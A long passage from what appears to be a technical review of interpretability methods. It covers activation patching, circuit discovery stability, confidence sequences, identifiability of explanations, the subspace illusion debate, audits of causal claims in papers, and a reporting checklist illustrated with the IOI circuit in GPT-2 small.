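A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether a dataset mixes different tasks either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, matching or beating each separate circuit on its own task. Nearly all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

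The same paper tests variants of a single task, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. As a remedy, the paper proposes grouping prompts by their individual attribution scores before averaging.

An older approach is to search for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and a published circuit on all million pairs.

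| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years (greater-than) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to copy the word "file" from it. The test is harsh because the corrupted IOI prompts could also change the place and the object, whereas the original pairs changed only the names. Even the average IOI divergence is large, so the circuit's problems under this test go well beyond a few odd prompts.

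Claims about bad cases need more data than claims about averages. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that one needs 1,282 independent samples to be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

### Intervals that allow for peeking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes them more likely to mistake a chance result for a real one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts the confidence sequence, a statistical tool for this situation. It gives an interval after every prompt, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value.

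The experimenter first has to state what they are estimating: the mean of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of prompts and of interventions. For patching, the score is the normalised effect with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The simplest interval for n prompts fixed in advance has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed chance of error. To make it valid at every n, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), and these smaller allowances add up to δ over all n. At n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

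A second construction is much tighter when scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the true mean is m. After n prompts with scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the gambler has

K(m) = product over t = 1 to n of (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m))

where the gambler chooses each stake λₜ before seeing Yₜ. If the mean really is m, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. The interval therefore contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units, for δ = 0.05.

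The experimenter may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution, divided by its probability under the sampling rule used. Mixing in some ordinary random sampling keeps these weights from becoming very large. But in tests on an image classifier, plain random sampling usually needed fewer runs, so most experimenters can skip the targeted sampling.

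Asiaee restored sets of heads from the clean run for IOI in GPT-2 small and measured recovery. The last two columns give how many samples the betting method needed to certify that mean recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Mean recovery | Samples for 0.90 | Samples for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
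| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 samples, the simple intervals of ±0.070 are too wide to separate any of these circuits. The betting intervals are about ±0.005, which is still too wide to rank the three largest. Running two candidates on the same samples and putting an interval around their difference is more sensitive. Asiaee's example compares two ways of simplifying a classifier of handwritten digits. They differed by 0.033, with a margin of ±0.067 under the simple method and ±0.016 under betting. Only the betting interval excludes zero, so it matters that the experimenter picks the method before seeing the results.

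These intervals don't show whether the score is the right one to use. Restoring three Name Movers recovers 96% of the behaviour only because it supplies the finished answer. Cutting scores off at 0 also hides any prompts on which a patch makes performance worse.

Choosing the best of many components can also create false confidence. If 144 heads all had no effect, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them. Dividing δ by 144 corrects for this and makes the simple fixed-sample interval only about 1.5 times as wide.

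### A routine for checking stability

1. Save the effect of every patch on every prompt. Then resample the prompts at least 100 times and recompute the averages, which takes no new model runs. Report an interval for each important component and how often it stays above the cut-off.

2. Make a separate map for each template, and for each name order or other structural feature. If the maps differ, publish them separately. If they agree, resample whole templates instead of single prompts, so that the intervals reflect how few templates there are.

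3. If an algorithm selected the circuit, rerun the whole search on several samples and with other reasonable settings. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, who got different but interchangeable circuits from repeated searches in Pythia models, suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

4. Confirm gradient-based scores with real patches on new prompts. Patch all the leading candidates, since the highest scores in a large sweep are partly luck. Then patch random groups of the low-scoring components, as *AtP* recommends, to put a limit on how large an effect the approximation could have missed.

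## Why several circuits and algorithms can fit the same evidence

Changing the corruption, the metric or the prompts can change a patch map, but even with a fixed method and perfect data, more than one explanation can fit the results. For example, the additive and interacting hypotheses agree on every single-site patch. When the explanations describe whole circuits and algorithms, many more of them can fit the same data.

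### What identifiability means

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ax, and its output is y = bh, so y = abx. If the output is always 6x, then ab must be 6. But a = 2 and b = 3 fit as well as a = 1 and b = 6, and more inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Measuring h would determine a, and therefore b. The product ab is therefore identifiable from inputs and outputs alone, but a and b are identifiable only if h can also be measured.

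Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both concern the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where it runs in the network.

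### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to count the explanations that pass, so they trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

- Circuit first. They tried every subnetwork, deleting everything outside it, and kept those that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. There were 85 of these perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. The average was 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
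- Algorithm first. They took two candidate algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and searched for neurons that could hold each intermediate value. To test a mapping, they copied the neurons' activations from one input to another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

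Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in more detail, and it helps explain these numbers. In one of its circuits, two first-layer neurons can be interpreted as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Both feed a second-layer neuron, which seems to compute different gates depending on the threshold that separates its 0s from its 1s.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | Second-layer neuron, threshold 0.777 | Second-layer neuron, threshold 0.987 |
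|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, the neuron already computes XOR. With the lower one, it could be computing "NAND or NOR" or copying NAND, because these differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. The circuit has 24 interpretations. In one, the output neuron copies this second-layer neuron and ignores the other neuron in that layer, while in another it negates the other neuron and ignores this one.

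The raw counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. In this second network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR had a perfect mapping, and all four are versions of "at least one input is 1, but not both". Two of them differ only by swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate values, and the other two add a redundant step. Most people would call this one algorithm. The difference in location is more substantial, since either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer can hold "at least one input is 1".

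As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

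By contrast, training a network on several logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, after which the trend was unclear. One would expect a reduction if a network with more to do has less spare capacity for alternative explanations.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs (plus the noise added to them), so the data rule out very little. The circuit test is also lenient. It checks only whether the answer is right, whereas an IOI circuit has to reproduce a graded preference over thousands of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers have only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models. They accept that the problem may not affect large models,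 but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

### Different circuits for the same task in Pythia

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract many and see whether their differences matter. Makou and colleagues did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a copying task in which a model given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D".

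They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and built each prompt from words in a single band. A fifth condition mixed the bands according to frequency. For every model and condition, they ran ACDC, the algorithm that removes connections one at a time, on three independent sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits in total.

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the models process rare words with partly different mechanisms.

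Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands.

| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 88% | 86% |

The differences between the circuits had little effect on their performance. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections that appeared in only one condition had an accuracy of zero on their own. Connections found in all five conditions did much worse than the larger set, recovering 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

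Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other two sets of prompts as on its own set.

But the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. Their results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, fit this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

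The way researchers score circuits can hide this variation. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. In the largest model, the strict core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. With source-level scoring, the strict core would look nearly complete, and the algorithm's choice of other connections would hardly seem to matter.

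Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits use the same mechanism, so Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the patch worked best in or near the last layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could write the same answer there in the same form.

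A control experiment makes the transfer results more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to give an answer it had memorised during training. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, while disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so these models used different parts for the two rules.

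The same procedure detected the difference in all six. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the procedure can find two mechanisms when they are this separate, but it might still miss a difference inside shared components, such as the different signals that Franco and colleagues found reaching Name Mover 9.9 when the order of the names changes.

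When two circuits for a task differ, the models may still be doing the same thing. ACDC may keep either of two routes that do the same job, as with an OR gate, and a small difference between prompts can decide which. Makou and colleagues' results show that the search is unstable and that several sets of connections are sufficient, but not that the intact model uses several independent routes. Researchers should run each circuit on the other's prompts before claiming two mechanisms.

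### The subspace illusion

A similar ambiguity arises inside a single component. Its activation is a long vector, and a particular piece of information may occupy only one direction in it. One can patch that direction alone:

patched activation = z + ((z′ − z) · v) v

Here z is the current activation, z′ is the activation from the other run, and v is a unit vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for a direction v whose patch changes the output in the intended way.

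*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3). The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

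| Patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0 in normal use, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching along the halfway direction, which combines the two, uses the difference in unit 1 to push unit 2 away from 0. The output then changes exactly as if the patch had found where the network stores x.

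They found the same pattern in IOI. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but earlier work had found no significant role for it. They trained directions in that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested them on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

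| Place | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without the unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Part of a direction is "unread" if it doesn't affect the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, the Name Movers' queries. Removing the unread part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but has little impact on the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that a direction can work without reflecting anything the layer has learned.

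### The reply and the learned excess

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information, and that interpretability methods should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also classifies good explanations as illusions. In the small network, unit 3 obviously stores x. But part of the unit 3 direction has no effect on the output, because changes to units 2 and 3 can cancel. When they remove this part and patch along the rest, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

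This number depends on whether one rescales the vector after removing the unread part. The removal leaves a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula needs a vector of length 1. With rescaling, the patch again gives exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction gives the same result when treated this way, because the part of it that the output reads points the same way. So the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their calculation. However, a network with only one output is a special case, and in IOI the test did separate the two directions.

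Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. A score of around 50% can come from a trivial change, such as the right name's probability falling from 0.505 to 0.5025. But Makelov and colleagues had already made the usual argument for continuous metrics, which seems right here too. They argue that a component that moves the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

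They have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found such directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL but trained each one on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may provide no evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the halfway direction raises the output by 4 and the direction perpendicular to it, within units 1 and 2, lowers it by 4, so patching both units in full leaves the output unchanged. For the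 MLP in IOI, the direction's effect is 46.7% and the whole activation's is −8%, so the rest of the activation would have to contribute about −55%.

Makelov and colleagues had already considered the possibility that the MLP contains two signals about the names which normally cancel. They think it unlikely, partly because directions that work exist even with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that the direction DAS finds depends heavily on the training objective. The usual objective rewards larger effects without limit. On a task about film reviews, the direction DAS learned just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

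A large effect is poor evidence that a learned direction is the right one, since many directions can change the answer and training favours those with large effects. The simplest safeguard is to patch the whole activation as well and report both effects. If patching the whole activation has no effect but patching part of it has a large one, the result needs evidence besides the size of the effect.

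### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some researchers are content with an explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it, even if other explanations would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have long accepted this situation, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues also consider the dispute over the subspace illusion resolved once each side states its goals. But stating goals doesn't seem enough to resolve it, because Wu and colleagues say that the directions are real features of the network, not merely useful ones.

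On the practical view, a map of a model is valuable because it helps people control the model, so it should show where edits will work. Meng and colleagues traced facts to middle-layer MLPs, then edited them by making a small change to the output weights of one such layer. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the tracing results don't show where these edits will work. Makelov and colleagues report that the edits also succeed in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

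Makelov and colleagues suggest that these edits can succeed in many layers because they create a new route to the desired answer, whether or not the model normally uses those layers to recall the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated the edits by intervening on a single direction. The intervention almost completely stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero.

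This doesn't refute the practical view, but anyone who defends an explanation as useful has to name the use and test it directly. A successful edit doesn't show that the explanation is accurate, and an accurate explanation of normal processing may be useless for editing. Whether an edit counts as successful also depends on the metric. Makelov and colleagues scored edits by the probability of the new answer, and they cite other work in which edits often failed to carry over to logically related facts.

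Others want to know what the model actually does, so they need a way to choose among the explanations that fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough. They ask why one additional node should be a reason to dismiss a completely different explanation, and in their experiments, simplicity could not narrow the explanations to one. Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit can also mislead, because it tends to leave out backup components and heads that work against the right answer, even though the model has them.

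Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about stricter forms of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. Under these, an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. In the second XOR network, it would have to describe what both the first and the third neurons do, instead of locating "at least one input is 1" in only one of them. But a language model has so many components that a complete account of them would be long and might not explain much to anyone.

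Stricter tests also raise the question behind the subspace illusion, which is whether dormant pathways count as part of the mechanism. One could force NAND to 0 and NOR to 1 to test whether the second-layer XOR neuron computes "NAND or NOR" or just copies NAND. The neuron's response would settle this, but no input puts the network in that state, so the result would matter little to someone who considers dormant pathways irrelevant to the mechanism.

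A more modest approach is to claim only what the surviving explanations have in common. In the second XOR network, all 12 mappings that pass the causal test have the middle neuron of the first hidden layer computing whether both inputs are 1. They differ on the neuron that performs the rest of the computation. The middle neuron's role is therefore identifiable among the formulas tested, much as the product ab was identifiable when a and b were not.

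## Reporting a localisation result with its method

When several explanations fit the same evidence, readers need to know exactly what the evidence was. For a patching result, that means knowing every choice behind the number. Under denoising, if x is a clean prompt from a set D and x′ is its corrupted version,

effect = average over x in D of [ m(M(x′) with c set to v) − m(M(x′)) ]

Here M is the model, m is the metric, c is the component, and v is the replacement value, which is c's activation on x. The choice of corruption determines x′, and the choice of direction determines which prompt the model runs on. Under noising, x and x′ swap places, and a fall in the metric usually counts as a positive effect.

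The effect therefore depends on the model, the prompts, the corruption, the component, the direction, the replacement value and the metric. If a paper omits any of these, readers can't tell which experiment would reproduce its number. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 2.58 for head 9.9 on IOI with denoising, which is about nine times the effect with noising.

### Two audits of published papers

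In causal inference, identification assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the data to support a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every route that matters, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They checked whether ten hand-picked papers from several areas of interpretability stated such assumptions.

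None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on the subspace illusion, were about how such scores can mislead.

Wang and colleagues compared their IOI circuit with a smaller, "naive" one that had no Backup or Negative Name Movers. The naive circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the naive circuit would therefore look better, even though it omits heads the model is known to use.

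But the same paper shows a weakness in the audit. Lin and Liu record it as having no test that could have counted against its claims, but Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still performed similarly. The circuit and the model did perform similarly when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. However, a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fails the hardest tests. These experiments directly test the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list, even though the paper has no section with that title.

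In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers using only the title, abstract and basic details such as the venue. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any paper, but this adds little because an abstract would rarely mention one. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used validation scores in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu warn against treating the counts as estimates for the whole field. The two audits make it fairly clear that sections on assumptions are not customary, but they don't establish how often papers discuss assumptions elsewhere.

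Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. State in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens when it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

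They borrow this norm from economics, and the comparison is imperfect. Economists need strong assumptions partly because they often can't intervene on what they study. An experimenter who patches a head observes the effect of that patch directly, with hardly any assumptions. Assumptions matter more when the experimenter claims that the head belongs to the mechanism, or that a set of heads is the mechanism.

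Lin and Liu expect the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and reply that such papers can avoid causal language. They also acknowledge that the new sections could turn into boilerplate. This seems the more serious worry, since "we assume the circuit is complete" takes no effort to write. The fourth requirement is the best protection, because meeting it means providing something that could show the assumption to be false.

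### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on how strong the claim is. They use Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the kind of evidence they need.

| Rung | Question | Example for IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A vary with B? | One can predict the right name from this head's output |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Restoring this head raises the logit difference on these prompts |
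| Counterfactual | For this particular input, would changing A have changed B? | On this prompt, the model would have answered "John" without this head |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions that define it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class). For a patch map, the estimand might be the average change in logit difference, and the interventions might replace activations with those from prompts with unrelated names. The equivalence class would contain every mechanism that would produce the same map.

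On this account, patching supports claims on the middle rung. Joshi and colleagues place claims that a component is necessary, or that a circuit is the only one, on the top rung. This seems too strict for necessity. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one head replaced and see whether the answer changes. The result depends on the replacement value, but once the experimenter has specified it, nothing has to be guessed. Uniqueness is much harder to establish because it requires ruling out untested alternatives.

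In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. The average rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64%. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". Excluding 12 claims flagged only for a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers the overall figure to 47.0%.

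These figures are less certain than their narrow range suggests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with some human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their estimates of the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also counted hedged claims, such as "may encode", as unhedged. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misinterpret papers and isn't evidence that the papers' findings are wrong.

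Even their own materials are inconsistent about "encodes", one of the most common verbs. The instructions for annotators put it on the top rung, while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Using the word for a correlation would therefore be two rungs too strong under the instructions but acceptable under the checklist. Authors can avoid the problem by describing the measurement, for example by writing "restoring the head raises the logit difference" instead of "the head encodes the name".

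### Whether there should be default choices

Reports need to state the corruption and metric used because not everyone uses the same ones. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where workable, and logit difference over probability. Miller and colleagues decline to prescribe one approach, writing that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

The two papers are more compatible than this suggests. Zhang and Nanda restored single components to look for candidates, while Miller and colleagues mostly tested finished circuits by replacing the activations outside them. Both groups worry that noise puts the model in states it would never normally reach. Partly for this reason, Miller and colleagues call mean and resampled activations more principled replacements than zeros and noise.

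A corruption that breaks the mechanism is a poor way to study it, so the argument against noise depends little on the question being asked. But the argument for logit difference depends on whether we want to explain only the model's choice between names, or also why it outputs a name at all. Zhang and Nanda favour logit difference partly because it ignores heads that raise all names equally, which they say shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues' choice between means and zeros depends on the same decision about what the task is. Logit difference is a good default for the narrower question, but it is the wrong metric for the broader one because it cancels the effect of raising all names equally.

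They seem to disagree about replacing activations with zeros. Zhang and Nanda's concern about unfamiliar inputs applies to ablations too, so they would presumably be wary of zeros even for the broader question. A different corrupted prompt might avoid the problem. Ending the sentence with "John gave a drink of" instead of "John gave a drink to" keeps the prompt the same length, but the model should then continue with a word like "water" rather than a name. Patching between the two prompts would help find what makes the model output a name, as long as the metric compares names with other words.

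It makes sense to start with Zhang and Nanda's defaults, depart from them when the question requires it, and explain why. Zhang and Nanda leave open which tokens to corrupt, and recommend trying different ones.

### Whether this makes every result relative

A patching result can be right or wrong about the model even though the effect it reports depends on the method. The effect of a drug also depends on the dose, the patients and the outcome measured, and doctors can still measure it correctly or incorrectly. Once a paper states the conditions, other researchers can repeat the experiment and find out if the reported number was wrong.

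A choice of method can also be wrong for the question being asked. Miller and colleagues are reluctant to call any method correct, but they hold that a circuit specified by its connections needs to be tested on connections, and one specified at particular token positions needs to be tested at those positions. Similarly, probability is the wrong metric for finding heads that suppress the right answer if the corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to almost zero.

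Agreement between methods is also evidence. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted either the repeated name (S2) or the first two names (S1 and IO), using both replacement and noise, and scored each version with three metrics. The table shows how many of the resulting 12 maps detected each head.

| Head | Class | Repeated name corrupted (of 6) | First two names corrupted (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 4 | 6 |
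| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0 | 5 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 6 | 2 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | 5 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 6 | 0 |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 4 | 0 |

Head 9.9 appears in 10 of the 12 maps, more than any other head. The two maps without it both came from adding noise to the repeated name, with probability or KL divergence as the metric.

Ranking the heads by their totals would be a mistake, though, because only methods that address the same question should count towards agreement. Head 8.6 appears in only half the maps, but these are all six that trace which name is repeated. The other six trace the names themselves and were never likely to show it.

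Ten maps are also much weaker evidence than ten independent experiments. If two methods each flag an irrelevant head 10% of the time, both will flag it 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when the same flaw causes the errors in both. All 12 of Zhang and Nanda's maps came from restoring one head at a time, in one model, on one kind of sentence, so they couldn't have revealed that head 9.9 ranks only twelfth under noising in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

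Methods with different weaknesses are more convincing together. Wang and colleagues also checked what head 9.9 would write if it attended entirely to a name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP, applied the head's weights, converted the result to logits, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test needs no corrupted prompt and no patch, so it shares few of a patch map's flaws. Unlike patching, it can't show how much the head matters to the answer.

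The same reasoning applies to metrics. Heimersheim and Nanda consider agreement among several metrics stronger evidence than any one metric alone. They trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### A checklist

The list below combines the recommendations in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* with the proposals from Lin and Liu and from Joshi and colleagues.

1. Write down the question, the hypotheses to be separated, and what would count against each. Note whether this happened before or after anyone saw the data. Kadu and colleagues did this for several predictions, and report two that failed.

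2. Describe the model, the prompts and the corruption. Include the templates, the number of prompts, any filters, and exactly which tokens changed.

3. Describe the patch: which components and token positions, how many at once, in which direction, and with what replacement value.

4. Define the metric and the order of averaging, and give the scores of both unpatched runs.

5. Save the internal activations as well as the outputs. When an experimenter patches one head, later heads respond, and the states they reach determine which hypotheses the experiment can separate.

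6. Match the range of interventions before comparing methods. Kadu and colleagues compared patching one attention layer with patching two together. Their single-layer patches went beyond the two prompts' activations, by half the distance between them at each end, while the joint patches did not. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching appeared to be worse at testing some hypotheses. When both used the same range, this happened in only 9.

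7. Hold out data. Anyone who uses some prompts or patches to choose a threshold or fit a model should test it on others. The cubic that Kadu and colleagues fitted to single-site results, which predicted the joint patches so badly, seemed to detect an interaction in 26 of 31 IOI runs and in none of 28 control runs. Under five other ways of estimating the error, it "detected" one in 8 to 16 of the control runs.

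8. Give each effect with an interval, and say how many components the search covered. If the experimenters could stop whenever the results looked good, the interval has to allow for that.

9. Report every variant, including those that disagreed and those that were inconclusive.

10. Choose wording that the evidence supports. If the claim goes beyond the measured effect, state the assumptions it needs and what would follow if they were false.

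11. Say where the result applies and what remains untested.

This is a lot to report for an exploratory heat map, and Joshi and colleagues say they don't want their own checklist to discourage exploratory work. For a first look, items 2 to 4 and 11 are probably enough. The rest matter more once a paper claims to have found a mechanism.

### Rewriting one claim

The version below states the claim "head 9.9 is responsible for IOI" more completely. The two confidence intervals and the choice of token positions are illustrative, and the other figures come from published experiments.

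In GPT-2 small, on 1,000 IOI prompts, restoring head 9.9's clean output at all token positions raises the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject by 2.58 (95% interval 2.47 to 2.69), the largest effect of any head. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names. Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35), which ranks twelfth of 144 heads. In separate tests with other corruptions and metrics, restoring the head had an effect at least two standard deviations from the mean in 10 of 12 maps. The two exceptions used noise on the repeated name, scored by probability or KL divergence. Replacing the outputs of all three Name Movers with their means lowers the logit difference by about 5%. These experiments do not cover other models or sentences outside the templates, give separate effects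 for each order of the names, or show that this is the only set of heads that could produce the behaviour.

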